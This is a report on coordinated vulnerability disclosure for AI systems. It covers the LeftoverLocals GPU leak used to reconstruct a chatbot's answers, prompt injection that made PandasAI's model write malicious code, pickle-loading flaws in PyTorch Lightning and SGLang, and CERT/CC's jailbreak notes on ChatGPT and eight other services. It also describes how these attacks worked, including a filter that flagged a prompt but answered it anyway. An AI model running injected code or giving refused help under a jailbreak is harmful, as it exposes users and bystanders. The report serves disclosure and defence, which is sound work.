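Suppose the list contained only two numbers, 2 and −1, and the public weights were (1, 0) for "yes" and (0, 1) for "no". The scores would be 2 for "yes" and −1 for "no", so the chatbot most likely wrote "yes". The attacker can repeat this for each token to follow the answer as the model writes it. The researchers could recognise the right 4 kilobytes almost every time because there were zeros on either side. Their reconstruction repeated some tokens, missed others and got a few wrong, including one that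 came out as "Facebook", but it was easily readable.

An important limitation of the demonstration is that it used a modified version of llama.cpp. Trail of Bits replaced the program's own routine for the last multiplication with one that keeps the whole list in local memory. The firm says that its replacement follows normal practice for GPU programming and that an attacker could defeat the original routine with more complicated algebra, but it didn't demonstrate that attack. It also treated the first step, recognising the model, as straightforward. The evidence for the memory leak is much stronger, since the test with the 123s depends on neither assumption.

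An attacker also needs to run code on the victim's machine while the victim is using the GPU. Trail of Bits observed the leak on shared Linux servers and desktop computers, including between Docker containers, which are supposed to isolate applications. It thought many cloud services were probably safe because they rarely let customers share a GPU. On phones, Trail of Bits could run two GPU apps at once only in particular circumstances. Web pages also seemed unable to exploit the leak, because the browser interface clears local memory before giving them access to it.

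### Seven vendors and 125 days

CERT/CC acknowledged the report on 11 September, began contacting vendors, and proposed publishing on 11 December, which allowed about twice its usual 45 days. AMD and Qualcomm acknowledged the disclosure within the week. On 22 September the case reached the Khronos Group, the industry body behind OpenCL and Vulkan, two of the programming interfaces through which an attacker could read the memory. Khronos put the researchers in touch with people at several of the affected vendors. Google and Microsoft joined the case later. On 22 November, Trail of Bits moved publication to 16 January 2024 because vendors had asked for more time. By its count, the vendors had 125 days in all.

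The responses from the seven GPU vendors varied widely:

| Vendor | Was it affected? | Position when the flaw became public |
|---|---|---|
| AMD | Yes | Still looking for a way to reduce the risk |
| Apple | Yes | Confirmed fixes in its A17 and M3 chips on 13 January; a MacBook Air with an M2 chip still leaked |
| Qualcomm | Yes | Had a firmware patch for some devices |
| Imagination | Yes, some GPUs | Had shipped a fix in December 2023 |
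| NVIDIA | No | Confirmed on 29 September that its devices were unaffected |
| Arm | No | Reviewed the researchers' odd readings and said they were not a leak |
| Intel | No sign of it | Did not respond |

It is unclear how much Apple took part. Trail of Bits writes in one place that Apple did not respond or engage, but elsewhere records a reply on 13 January, three days before publication, after several attempts to reach the company through CERT/CC. In *LeftoverLocals*, the paper version of the firm's account, Sorensen and Khlaaf (2024) report testing only two Intel GPUs and not seeing the leak. NVIDIA may have been safe because academics had found similar leaks in its GPUs years earlier.

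Bringing in companies beyond the GPU makers helped. The researchers had found no leak on the Imagination device they tested, but two days before publication Google told them it had seen a leak on other Imagination devices. Google also scheduled protections for Chromebooks with AMD and Qualcomm chips for the day of the announcement. A researcher writing to each GPU vendor separately might have gotten neither the report nor the protections. Still, the coordinator could not make anyone reply, and four months was not long enough for AMD to produce a fix.

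CERT/CC published its advisory on 16 January and warned that a solution would need hardware makers, software libraries, programmers and standards bodies to cooperate. To fix the leak, the GPU has to clear local memory after each kernel, before any other kernel can run. Some AMD drivers already tried to do this with a separate kernel, but a listener could get into the queue ahead of it. Programmers could instead make their own kernels write zeros to local memory before finishing, but many would find this difficult because the relevant code is often deep inside libraries written by someone else.

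AMD's security bulletin *GPU Memory Leaks* rates the flaw "medium" and describes a mode that stops processes from running on the GPU in parallel and clears data between them. AMD began releasing the mode in May 2024. It is off by default, so a patched driver doesn't protect a machine unless an administrator also turns the mode on, which can slow the GPU down. In July 2025, AMD was still planning to release the Windows versions for some of its cards that October, two years after the first report.

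Despite these delays, LeftoverLocals suited CERT/CC's process far better than the 2020 note did. The affected products had identifiable makers who could change them, and the leak broke a written rule. Trail of Bits points to the Vulkan specification, which forbids an implementation from violating an operating system's guarantees about which processes can see each other's memory. Breaking that rule meets CERT/CC's definition of a vulnerability, so nobody had to decide what counts as correct behaviour for a model. The leak is also fairly loosely connected to AI, since it could expose data from image processing or scientific computing too.

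It is unclear whether AISIRT had any part in the case. Ben Koo and Vijay Sarvepalli wrote the advisory, and Trail of Bits thanks them, as members of CERT/CC, for organising the disclosure. Neither organisation mentions AISIRT in its account. McIlvenny and Touhill cited memory leaks in GPU kernels as an example of threats to AI when they spoke at RSA, but Infosecurity Magazine does not report them saying that their team handled this case.

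### Ordinary bugs in AI software

Most of the AI products in CERT/CC's later notes had more familiar problems, but PandasAI, an open-source library that lets people question their data in plain English, had a less familiar one. A language model turns each question into Python or SQL code, which the library then runs. CERT/CC's *PandasAI interactive prompt function can be exploited to run arbitrary Python code* (2025), published that February, attributes the vulnerability to the library trusting whatever code the model produced. Anyone with access to the chat box could use prompt injection, wording a request so that the model wrote malicious code. NVIDIA's AI red team got past the library's restrictions this way and reported the vulnerability.

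The case had a CVE ID, CVE-2024-12366, and SinaptikAI, which maintains PandasAI, responded by adding a choice of security settings and a sandbox, an isolated area for running code. These measures limit what an attacker can do, but they don't teach a language model to separate instructions from data, which CERT/CC called a "fundamental challenge" for chatbots and agents. SinaptikAI could deal with the flaw without repairing the model because it controlled the software around it.

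PyTorch Lightning, a widely used framework for training models, had an older kind of bug. The framework loads saved models in a Python format called pickle, which stores data along with instructions for rebuilding it. Python carries out those instructions when it opens the file, so a malicious model file can take over the computer that loads it. PyTorch, the underlying library, has a setting that accepts only weights, but PyTorch Lightning did not require it. Kasimir Schulz of the security firm HiddenLayer found five places where this made the framework vulnerable.

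CERT/CC's *Multiple deserialization vulnerabilities in PyTorch Lightning 2.4.0 and earlier versions* (2025) records that CERT/CC notified the vendor, Lightning AI, on 10 April 2024 and had received no statement when it published on 3 April 2025. The advisory doesn't explain why CERT/CC waited 358 days when its policy allows publication after 45. It lists no CVE IDs, only CERT/CC's own numbers for the five flaws, so scanners would probably miss them. This was a conventional bug with a known remedy, but the process worked worse than it had for the stranger flaw in PandasAI, mainly because Lightning AI, unlike PandasAI's vendor, didn't answer.

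The same thing happened repeatedly in 2026 with SGLang, an open-source program for running language models on servers. CERT/CC published five notes on it between March and July, covering 14 flaws. Version 0.5.10 fixed the three flaws in the first note, two of which let an attacker run code on the server by sending it a malicious pickle file. After that, CERT/CC's attempts to work with the maintainers failed each time. It contacted them on 2 April about the flaws in *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026), heard nothing, and published the note 46 days later, on 18 May. CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026) also reports no patch and no reply.

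The largest batch came on 30 July and contained six flaws, which did have CVE IDs. One could let an outsider copy all of a model's weights if the operator had set no access keys. Another came from loading model files without PyTorch's weights-only setting, the same mistake as in PyTorch Lightning more than a year earlier. CERT/CC had no patches to offer, so it advised operators to keep the affected interfaces off untrusted networks. It also noted that the maintainers had started replacing pickle with a safer format, so they were evidently working on the underlying problem even though coordination had failed.

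CERT/CC also published *Ollama GGUF Quantization Remote Memory Leak* (2026), which describes how someone able to upload a model to Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, could read the server's memory. In January 2026, CERT/CC described flaws in the internal tools of The Librarian, an assistant that manages people's email and documents. Vulners, a searchable collection of security advisories, lists a March note on MS-Agent, a framework for AI agents that could run commands an attacker placed in a chat prompt.

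AI is still a minority of CERT/CC's published work. Its listing for 14 January to 11 July 2025 includes 15 notes, four of them on AI products, including two on jailbreaks. A later listing includes 15 notes published between 7 August and 16 September 2026, three of them on AI software. One of these covers a flaw in Hugging Face's Transformers library, which saved code from the internet to disk before checking that the user had agreed. The AI share hardly changed, but CERT/CC published the second 15 notes in less than a quarter of the time.

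### When models find the flaws

AI models are also increasing the number of reports that coordinators and vendors receive. The CVE Program (2026) held a forum on the subject in July, where participants described a growing workload at every stage, from checking reports to assigning CVE IDs. They also stressed that more vulnerabilities don't automatically mean more risk.

The increase in reports may weaken the case for embargoes. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a post to a security mailing list, the open-source developer Stanley (2026) describes a "seemingly unending deluge" of reports from researchers using language models. He was tempted to assume that others could easily find the same flaws, in which case keeping them secret would achieve little. He also worried that AI companies might train on prompts about unpublished flaws and so help other users find them.

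Stanley raised these as questions and had no figures on how often people rediscover a flaw. His argument seems strongest for bugs like SGLang's, since a simple text search can find code that opens pickle files. Finding LeftoverLocals required tests on physical devices, so keeping it secret for 125 days probably helped more.

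## The 2025 jailbreak notes and the search for a common reporting route

In early 2025, CERT/CC published two vulnerability notes on jailbreaks, which get a chatbot to give answers that its developer meant it to refuse, such as instructions for making weapons. Jailbreaks are much harder to fix than the bugs in PyTorch Lightning and SGLang, which had known remedies even when nobody answered CERT/CC's messages.

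The first note was VU#733789, CERT/CC's *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025). Dave Kuszmar had reported the jailbreak. CERT/CC notified OpenAI on 16 December 2024 and published the note on 30 January 2025, 45 days later.

CERT/CC's staff tried the jailbreak. ChatGPT removed their prompt, displayed a message saying the prompt violated the usage policies, and then answered it anyway, several times in a row. Researchers disagree about what counts as an AI vulnerability, but this comes close to CERT/CC's definition because OpenAI had a written policy and its software detected the violation without preventing it. It is still unclear whether a rule about what a chatbot may discuss is a *security* policy.

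CERT/CC wrote that OpenAI had mitigated the vulnerability. It quoted a spokesperson who thanked CERT/CC for the report but did not say what OpenAI had changed. The vendor entry on the same page lists OpenAI's status as "unknown" and records that CERT/CC received no statement, perhaps because the spokesperson replied outside VINCE.

### Eight services and one vendor statement

CERT/CC published the second note, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (VU#667211), on 25 April 2025. It covers two jailbreaks, one from Kuszmar and one from Jacob Liddle. The first affects eight services: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral AI. The second affects all of them except Meta AI. Almost the same wording worked on every service, which CERT/CC took as a sign of a systemic weakness.

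| Vendor | Notified | Days before publication | Statement in the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI, OpenAI | 6 March | 50 | None |
| DeepSeek | 6 March | 50 | Yes, dated 27 March |
| Meta | 18 March | 38 | None |
| X | 8 April | 17 | None |
| Microsoft | No entry | – | – |

CERT/CC doesn't explain why it contacted Meta and X later than the others. It names Microsoft's Copilot as affected by both jailbreaks but includes no vendor entry for Microsoft, so readers can't tell whether anyone warned the company.

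DeepSeek's reply suggests that the report included text that looked like the model's internal parameters and its system prompt, the hidden instructions a developer gives a chatbot. DeepSeek said the model had made this text up, so nothing had leaked. It called the problem "a traditional jailbreak attack" rather than "an architectural-level vulnerability" and promised to keep improving its protections.

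CERT/CC therefore lists DeepSeek as "not affected" by the first jailbreak, though the main text names it among the affected services. Both descriptions make some sense, because DeepSeek disputed what to call the behaviour but didn't deny that it happened. But "not affected" normally means that a product is safe from the flaw, so a company could choose DeepSeek's chatbot because it misunderstood the listing.

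The note also says "various affected vendors" provided statements and changed their services to prevent the jailbreak. Six of the seven vendor entries contain no statement, and the seventh, DeepSeek's, doesn't mention a specific change. Other vendors may have replied by email, as OpenAI apparently had in January, but the note doesn't identify which services changed or how. In the LeftoverLocals case, by contrast, only Intel's position was missing when the flaw became public.

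### Whether such notes are worth publishing

The April case gives the better argument for involving a coordinator. If Kuszmar had told only OpenAI, the other seven services would probably have stayed vulnerable. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. Unlike a message to a company's support address, a note also creates a dated public record that several large companies knew about a problem. Such a record was much of what advocates of full disclosure wanted from CERT/CC in the 1990s.

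CERT/CC called the jailbreaks "of low severity on their own", though it thought their spread across many services increased the risk. Chatbot users could do little with the information, because someone who uses ChatGPT through a website has no update to install and usually can't see when OpenAI changes the system.

That also makes a fix hard to confirm. A chatbot can give different answers to the same prompt, so one refusal proves little, and a filter that catches the reported wording may miss a paraphrase. Longpre and colleagues note that hosted services often hide their version numbers and that outsiders may not be able to reproduce a flaw once the vendor has acted. Neither note reports a retest. CERT/CC could have repeated its January test after OpenAI's change and published how often the jailbreak worked before and after. A drop from 18 successes in 20 attempts to one in 20, for example,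 would have been useful evidence even without a version number.

The January note is harder to justify than the April one because it concerned a single vendor with its own reporting channels. If those channels had worked well for jailbreaks, the note would have been largely unnecessary.

### What vendors accept

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors drawn from the research firm Gartner's product lists. It found no public reporting channel at 96 vendors (36 percent), and only 48 (18 percent) mentioned AI flaws in their policies.

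Eleven policies mentioned jailbreaks. Three accepted reports of them and eight excluded them, so the study's 27 percent acceptance rate comes from a very small group. But ten of the 14 policies that mentioned prompt injection accepted reports of it, and all nine that mentioned unauthorised access to data accepted reports of that. Vendors were generally more willing to accept reports of broken security guarantees than reports of objectionable output.

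The vendors gave several reasons for excluding jailbreaks. Google said that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing all of them might be infeasible. OpenAI said model security issues "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". Piao and colleagues compare chatbots to spell-checkers, since nobody expects the makers of a spell-checker to stop it from correcting abusive messages. The comparison seems weak for the most serious cases, because good instructions for a weapon could increase the danger far more than correct spelling does.

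The study may understate how many reports vendors accept. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had fixed AI vulnerabilities even though its policy did not mention them. Piao and colleagues also could not see the rules of private bug bounty programs, which pay invited researchers for reports.

A year later, two researchers who look for jailbreaks professionally complained that little had improved. Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for developers, and Rich Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, another AI safety nonprofit. Their main complaints in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) were that many developers have no official channel for reporting jailbreaks, that those with one usually require a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), and that developers grade the severity of reports themselves, often by unpublished criteria.

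By their account, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with any concrete reporting route. Both ran application-only bounty programs for jailbreaks that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic barred participants from disclosing even resolved jailbreaks without its consent. The agreements also left it unclear whether a researcher could warn a second developer whose model had the same weakness. Such terms might have prevented a participant from bringing a case like VU#667211 to CERT/CC.

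Barton-Cooper also described trying to report a jailbreak to xAI in October 2025. He emailed the company's safety address with screenshots, including redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on making a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. This is one person's experience, and both writers have an interest in better terms for people who find jailbreaks, but the NDA terms they quote come from the companies themselves. The writers suggest that companies may be reluctant to reply for fear of lawsuits, since a written record of a known risk could later help someone sue. This is plausible, but they offer no evidence that it explains why xAI sent no further reply.

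Barton-Cooper and Gleave's best counterexample is a program Anthropic opened for reporting jailbreaks that make its Claude Fable 5 model help with cyberattacks. Anyone can submit a report without an NDA, tell other affected vendors, and publish after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. The US government had cut off access to the model over an alleged jailbreak just days after its release, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the better terms to this outside pressure. The program shows that a developer can accept such terms, though it doesn't pay for reports and covers only cyberattacks.

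They also dispute Google's view that jailbreaks take long-term work to fix, since some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples. If a few examples can protect against hundreds of variants, every report is valuable to every developer, and NDAs that stop researchers from sharing reports do real damage. But if each fix blocks only one wording, running a careful 45-day case for every jailbreak is mostly wasted effort.

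### An independent panel and legal protection

DeepSeek and CERT/CC disagreed about whether a jailbreak was a vulnerability, and nobody had the job of deciding. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) had already proposed a way to settle such disputes. Developers would set out what a model is for in an extended model card, and an independent panel would rule on contested reports. The framework also includes automated checks of reported flaws and a way to widen the range of problems people can report.

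Organisers tried this approach with hundreds of participants at the 2024 Def Con hacker conference. Participants received a model card defining the model's intended use. They prepared statistical evidence of flaws and could take disputes to a panel. Longpre and colleagues say the event showed that structured outside evaluation is feasible at scale. Their assessment isn't independent, because one of them, Avijit Ghosh, also co-wrote the original proposal. The approach is also easier to use at a conference than in a dispute with a company that hasn't agreed to the panel's authority. Requiring statistical evidence would still help with jailbreaks, because a coordinator could compare the success rate before and after a fix.

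*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by a larger group that included AISIRT's Lauren McIlvenny, focuses on the people who find flaws. Drawing on software security practice, it recommends that evaluators submit standard flaw reports and that developers set up disclosure programs to coordinate the handling of flaws that affect many systems. It also recommends that developers offer safe harbours, which are promises not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* describes the practice the group wanted to replace, in which people either emailed a developer privately and heard no more, or posted the flaw on social media.

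Some developers already offered safe harbours. Piao and colleagues found them in 67 percent of the policies that mentioned AI, compared with 18 percent of those that did not. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that this protection may not cover jailbreaks if the policy excludes them. Testing for harmful answers usually requires breaking the developer's usage rules.

### How a FLARE-AI report reaches a vendor

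Members of the same group then built FLARE-AI, an open-source website for reporting flaws. They first compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including two from CERT/CC. MITRE's reporting form had 53 fields, while one of OpenAI's had seven. CERT/CC's had up to 29, of which 13 were required.

CERT/CC designed its *Vulnerability Reporting Form* for conventional products. The form uses a router as an example of a product name and asks for a version number "such as 1.2.4". Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they needed other details to reproduce a chatbot's behaviour, such as the mode the model was in and whether the user had reached it through a website, a programming interface or another company's product. However, CERT/CC's form was one of only two that asked whether the reporter had already published the flaw or was about to. Recipients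 considered this information critical for deciding which reports to handle first.

A tester who found a jailbreak that works on eight chatbots, as Kuszmar did, could report it through FLARE-AI. The tester would first state whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the site refuses the report and directs the tester to the appropriate authorities, because possessing the material can be illegal. Otherwise, the first two answers determine which questions come next.

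The tester must fill in six fields and can fill in up to 30. When the tester names the affected models, the software displays policies that the flaw may violate and suggests who should receive the report. It then produces a file in a standard format that other programs can read. By default the site stores nothing, so the tester can download the file and send it privately, or choose recipients from a list of developers, coordinators and databases.

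If the tester chooses CERT/CC, the report goes into VINCE. Carnegie Mellon University says that staff from CERT/CC and AISIRT will review it and, if they think it warrants a case, arrange disclosure with the developers and with companies that build the models into other products. They can also assign CVE IDs and publish a vulnerability note. McIlvenny argues for including a coordinator because a person who finds a flaw in one model usually doesn't check which other products share it.

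FLARE-AI might have improved the handling of the April 2025 case. Its form would have prompted Kuszmar to list every affected service, and all eight developers, including Microsoft, could have received the report on the same day. But FLARE-AI can't make a developer reply, explain its fix or accept the word "vulnerability". Vendors can still stay silent after CERT/CC takes a case, as six did in that note.

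There is little evidence about how well the site works. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) announced its release on 1 July in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. They described it as a demonstration that could deliver reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. Neither their announcement nor the university's gives the number of reports submitted. Longpre and colleagues had asked security researchers to try early versions by reporting flaws they had already found, and used their comments to improve the form. They left for later study whether the site leads to more reports or faster fixes. In August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave called the site a concrete first step, but still early and dependent on developers choosing to take part.

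They want an organisation that would do more than FLARE-AI does. It would check who is submitting reports, grade every jailbreak by one published standard, and warn all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time. After a limited embargo, it would help the finder publish, pay a bounty from a developer-supported fund, and release figures on how quickly each developer fixes its models. CERT/CC is their model, though they don't discuss its two jailbreak notes. Common grading would address the kind of disagreement that DeepSeek raised, and published repair times would make it more embarrassing for developers not to respond. Both depend on developers joining, which those slowest to fix their models would have the least reason to do.

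CERT/CC's route to the government has also changed. CISA scheduled a separate platform, VINCE-NT, for launch on 17 September 2026 and required everyone reporting vulnerabilities to the agency to use it after 17 November. Reporters can still contact CERT/CC through the older VINCE, which FLARE-AI connects to. Those who expect CISA to act now have to make sure their report also reaches VINCE-NT.

### The federal clearinghouse

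Carnegie Mellon University suggested that FLARE-AI and CERT/CC could become part of a federal AI cybersecurity clearinghouse. President Trump ordered its creation on 2 June 2026, and the administration launched it as Gold Eagle in mid-July. The White House (2026) announced that Gold Eagle had already begun receiving vulnerability reports and deciding which were most urgent.

Accounts differ on who runs Gold Eagle. CyberScoop's *White House details 'Gold Eagle' clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* says the Treasury manages it with contributions from other agencies and industry. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, names the Treasury, CISA and the Defense Department as joint managers. According to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026), the administration had not said at launch which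 agency would oversee daily work, how it would protect sensitive data, or how Gold Eagle would fit with CISA's existing programs. Like CERT/CC, Gold Eagle mainly coordinates repairs and doesn't order companies to make them.

The SEI helped to build the platform that receives reports. CyberScoop and The Record refer to a system called "VINTS", but the full name they give, the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment, is VINCE's. VINTS is probably a version of VINCE, so CERT/CC's methods may have shaped the clearinghouse even if its staff don't run it.

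Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, reported that outside experts considered the government's promises for Gold Eagle overblown but thought it could help organisations decide what to patch first. GovCIO's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense* adds that the clearinghouse will succeed only if companies trust it enough to share what they find.

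For jailbreaks, the more basic problem is that the administration created Gold Eagle mainly to deal with the many software flaws that people are now finding with AI, rather than flaws in AI systems themselves. The clause that sets up the clearinghouse, in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, covers scanning for "software vulnerabilities", confirming them and distributing patches. SGLang's unsafe loading of pickle files would clearly qualify, but a jailbreak might not, and the clearinghouse would have no patch to distribute for it.
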